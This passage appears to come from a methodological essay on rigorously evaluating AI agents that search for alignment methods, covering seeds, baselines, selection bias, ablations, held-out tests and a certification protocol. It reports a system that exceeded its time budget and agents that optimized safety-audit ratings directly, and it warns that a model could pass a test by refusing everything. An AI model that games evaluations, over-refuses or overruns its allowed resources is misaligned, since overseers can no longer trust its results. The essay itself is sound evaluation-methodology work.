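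Equal budgets also need enforcement. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines a comparison of programs that build machine learning models automatically, each with a nominal limit of 60 seconds. AutoGluon stayed close to the limit. FLAML took a median of 70 seconds and a maximum of 689. Orcetra checked the time only between candidates and ran for up to 1,351 seconds. Memory matters too, and Ferreira and colleagues capped it at 80 gigabytes for every method they compared.

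This control depends on the engineer's choice of technique. On sycophancy, for example, an engineer who picked ordinary finetuning instead of self-distillation would have given the agents an easy baseline to beat. Tuning two leading techniques and splitting the runs between them would reduce that risk.

### Independent proposals from the same model

For this control, researchers ask the agents' language model for 150 methods without showing it any earlier method or its score. In Chen and colleagues' setup, this means removing the leaderboard, the shared forum and the memory file where each agent records what it has tried. The survey, web search, rules and code monitor stay. The untrained model's score also stays, because the agents know it before their first experiment. Researchers should also let the language model fix code that crashes, because an error message doesn't show how well a method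 works.

Independent proposals can all run in parallel. On mathematical problems, Gideoni and colleagues needed one to three hours for their simple baselines and about ten hours for ShinkaEvolve.

The result should be a curve of the expected best score after each number of tries, shown next to the same curve for the agents. If the curves coincide, feedback added nothing, and the gain came from the language model and the literature it drew on. If the agents' curve is higher, the agents may have learned from their results, but one search is weak evidence because another could end differently.

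Running the control on all ten alignment failures would help with this. If feedback made no difference, the agents would lead on nine or ten of them only about 1% of the time, so a lead on that many would be good evidence even with one search per failure.

This comparison can't show whether the methods are better than standard ones, because the same language model writes the methods on both sides.

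### Fresh seeds for the finalists

Researchers should retrain the top five methods on a leaderboard with five new seeds each before trusting their ranking. This helps identify methods that ranked highly because of a lucky seed. A method that happens to suit a particular set of 200 test questions will still suit them after retraining, so the new scores should come from new questions where possible.

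Five runs per method give only a rough estimate of its average score. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for that average extends about 1.24s either way, and two methods' averages have to differ by nearly 1.5s for the difference to be statistically significant. Many finalists will therefore be statistically indistinguishable, and researchers can choose among them on other grounds, such as which one least damages the model's general ability.

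Picking the best of the five retrained methods brings back some selection bias. If all five are equally good, the highest average will exceed the true value by about 0.5s. This is much less than the 2.65s expected from picking the best of 150 single scores, but still a reason to take the reported figure from a separate test.

Readers also need to know how many methods the agent tried. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems with identical true performance and let one of them try more candidates. That system's best score on the data used for selection was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. A reader who saw only the two systems' best scores would have thought the one with more tries was better.

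An agent that proposes many harmful edits and keeps any that seem to help can record steady progress while its program gets worse, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) illustrates. Suppose an edit lowers true performance by e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e. About 16% of such edits will look like improvements. The measurement error in those cases averages 1.53e, so a loss of e appears as an average gain of 0.53e. Researchers can catch this by retraining both the starting program and the final one with fresh seeds.

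Rerunning a program with fresh seeds tests that particular program, but a laboratory may want to know whether the idea behind it works. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many programs from fixed descriptions of ideas for improving a classifier. They chose programs on one part of the data and scored them on another. On 18 tasks, they compared the chosen programs with new ones that agents wrote from the same descriptions. They did this with two kinds of agent, one with tight limits on its work and one with more freedom.

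| Agent | Gain of chosen programs (points) | Gain of new programs from the same ideas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limits | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| More freedom | 0.80 | 0.35 |

More than half of each gain disappeared when agents reimplemented the ideas. A few tasks account for much of the drop, which was only 0.02 to 0.03 points on the median task. Someone reusing the chosen program can still expect most of its gain, but anyone rebuilding the method for another model should first test a new implementation.

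The same paper gives a rule for dividing the money between new implementations and new seeds. The best number of seeds per implementation is:

K = (σ_R / σ_M) × √(c_M / c_R)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation between seeds, and σ_M is the standard deviation between implementations. The resources needed to write one program and to do one training run are c_M and c_R, respectively. In these experiments, most programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, so a second seed was worthwhile only if writing a program took roughly 10 to 13 times the resources of training it. Language model training may vary more between seeds, which would make extra seeds more useful.

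### One component at a time

An agent's method may combine a loss function, generated data, a learning-rate schedule and extra steps such as activation steering. Researchers can remove each part in turn or replace it with the standard version, then retrain. Lindauer and Hutter consider this especially important when a paper changes more than its search method, because readers can't tell from the headline score which change mattered.

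Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method before training, including the objective, the data and the training settings. A monitor rejected code that did something materially different. The descriptions make it easier to test the parts of each method, some of which may contribute little, because they already list those parts.

Removing one part at a time can mislead when parts interact. In the ResNet-200 experiments, dropout lowered accuracy until the researchers also reduced the weight decay. Adjusting one or two settings after each removal gives a fairer result. Conversely, adding the agent's extra data or longer training to the standard method shows how much of the gain they account for.

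Testing whether part of the agents' working environment mattered, such as the shared forum or the literature survey, requires rerunning the whole search from scratch without it, several times. Removing parts of the winning method doesn't show this.

### A final test outside every choice

A test stops being independent once researchers use it to choose something. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark this way, which left the Petri audit as the final test. In the searches on larger models, agents optimized Petri ratings directly, so Petri was not an independent test there.

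*Winning by Peeking* estimates the bias that comes from breaking this rule. Orcetra reported the highest test score among the roughly 40 candidates it tried in a minute. With a typical test set of 6,000 rows and an average accuracy of 74.9%, one score has a standard error of 0.56 points. The paper's upper estimate of the bias is 2.72 times that, or about 1.5 points. On 78% of the datasets, the gap between Orcetra and its best competitor was smaller than this estimate. The real bias is probably smaller too, because the candidates share the same test rows and make many of the same mistakes.

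When agents do safety research, someone outside the project should write or hold the final test and run it once. The test should use situations unlike those in the benchmarks the agents optimized for and, where possible, a judge from a different model family than theirs. It should also include harmless requests and ordinary instructions, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

Even an untouched test covers only what its designers thought to measure. The unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about could affect the test too, and a good result would then increase confidence in a model that is still unsafe.

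### What carries over from architecture search

Lindauer and Hutter list 14 practices for architecture search, and most apply to agents with little change. Researchers should release the training code and the search code, even if it is untidy. They should evaluate every method the same way and report performance at each level of compute, not just at the end. For agents, the random sampling baseline becomes a single proposal from the language model, and the random search baseline becomes the best of many independent proposals.

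Lindauer and Hutter define a NAS benchmark as a dataset, a search space and runnable training code with fixed hyperparameters. This definition needs adapting for agents because they write their own training code. Researchers have to fix the target model, the training time, the permitted data, the tools, the prompt and the available literature instead.

The same applies to counting resources. If a project runs k searches, then tests the k winners and trains one final network, its total cost is:

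k × (search time + validation time) + final training time

For agents, the total should also include the literature survey, the code monitor, all language-model use and the hours people spent improving the agents' prompts. Lindauer and Hutter reject vague statements such as "we slightly tuned" the settings because nobody can reproduce that tuning or estimate how much effort it took.

Publishing exact seeds is harder because many agents run on a company's hosted model, which may not let users fix the seed or identify the version of the weights. Researchers can still save every prompt, program and score, and repeat the whole search to measure how much the result varies.

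No table of precomputed scores like NAS-Bench-101 could cover every program an agent might write, so agent researchers lose the method that takes the least compute to repeat a search hundreds of times.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

The group that studied new implementations has also proposed a formal audit of what an agent's experiments contributed. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, call it the Discovery Certification Protocol. Before the agent starts, researchers register the task, model, tools, budget, baseline and pass marks. The audit then has three gates:

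1. Usefulness. The agent's final output must beat the baseline on sealed data by a minimum margin, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.
2. Recovery. Fresh agents get the same model, background, starting data, tools and budget, plus every web page the original agent read. They do not get its history or any new measurements. The claim fails if any of them comes within a small tolerance of the original score, whatever method it used.
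3. Feedback. This gate is optional. Pairs of agents continue from the same checkpoint, one with the true results of its experiments and the other with neutral messages. The agents with true results must do better by a set margin.

If no fresh agent recovers the score, the protocol puts an upper limit on how often one would. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to an accepted error rate α gives:

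upper limit on p = 1 − α^(1/n)

After 96 failures, researchers can say with 99% confidence (α = 0.01) that a fresh attempt would succeed less than 4.7% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 459 failures.

Ning and colleagues tested the protocol on small tasks. In two of them, the agent had to work out how four on-or-off choices affect the performance of a prediction program, using data on yachts or radar signals. The agent knew the scores of two of the 16 possible combinations, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. On both tasks, none of the 96 fresh agents matched the original score.

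This result is unsurprising, because the fresh agents lacked eight measurements that the evaluator had inserted into the original agent's answer. It shows that the measurements were necessary, but not that the agent chose them well, since an agent that measured eight combinations at random would have had the same kind of advantage. The control with independent proposals is still necessary, because it gives both sides the benefit of scoring the same number of candidates.

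In one packing problem, an agent had to choose items within several limits. A fresh agent without feedback scored 0.936, slightly above the original agent's 0.935. The claim failed at the recovery gate because the experiments hadn't been needed to reach a good score.

Passing that gate doesn't mean the result is easy to repeat. With true feedback, new agents reached the original level in 9 of 30 attempts on the yacht task and 16 of 30 on the radar task. The feedback gate was inconclusive for both tasks. Two artificial tasks, choosing database indexes and tuning a simulated chemical reaction, passed all three gates.

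Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves, and formal certification would require an independent authority. They also corrected their checking software after it marked the feedback result on the database task inconclusive. The task passed only with the corrected version. The raw data and thresholds didn't change, but an outside auditor would make such a correction easier to trust.

The recovery gate would take a great deal of compute for the alignment agents. The protocol counts a best-of-150 search as one attempt, so 96 attempts would mean training 14,400 models. Researchers could instead count each independent proposal as an attempt. If 150 proposals all failed to match the winner, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3.0% per proposal at α = 0.01. But if the true rate were that high, another 150 proposals would have a 99% chance of including a success, so a low limit per proposal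 doesn't show that a full search would be unlikely to succeed.

### What the controls would cost

The compute estimates below are simple arithmetic based on half a GPU-hour of training per method, not figures that Chen and colleagues report. They exclude scoring and language-model use.

| Step | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 150 | 75 |
| Five finalists, five seeds each | 25 | 12.5 |
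| Independent proposals | 150 | 75 |
| Tuned standard method | 150 | 75 |
| Five finalists from each control, five seeds each | 50 | 25 |
| Four components removed in turn, three seeds each | 12 | 6 |

The original search, retraining its finalists and one full control take 162.5 GPU-hours in total. Everything in the table takes 268.5, about 3.6 times as many as the search alone. The final test needs no training, but long audits and judge models can still be expensive. Independent proposals also require the language model to write 150 programs, while the classical tuner hardly uses a language model.

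An evaluation on a tight budget should still include the final test and retrain the finalists. Retraining adds only 17% to the GPU-hours, and the two controls together give the best evidence that the model is safer. Testing the method with components removed also takes little compute, but it can wait if nobody plans to reuse or simplify the method.

The two large controls can be shorter. Researchers could sample 50 independent proposals and compare them with the agents' first 50 methods, which keeps the budgets equal and takes 25 GPU-hours instead of 75. A tuner with 50 runs would take the same time and may not need more, because classical tuners in the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues matched a code-editing agent's result about four times as fast.

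Retraining the best method from each of these shorter controls, and the best of the agents' first 50 methods, would add 7.5 GPU-hours. All five controls would then take about 76 GPU-hours of training, roughly as much as the original search. The shorter comparison would miss an advantage that appears only late in a search. That risk seems modest here, because the agents' best score reached, on average, about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run.

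If the budget covers only one of the two controls, a funder comparing agents with ordinary engineering should run the tuned standard method. A laboratory that wants agents to plan their own research should instead sample independent proposals, because that comparison tests whether the agents learned anything from their experiments.
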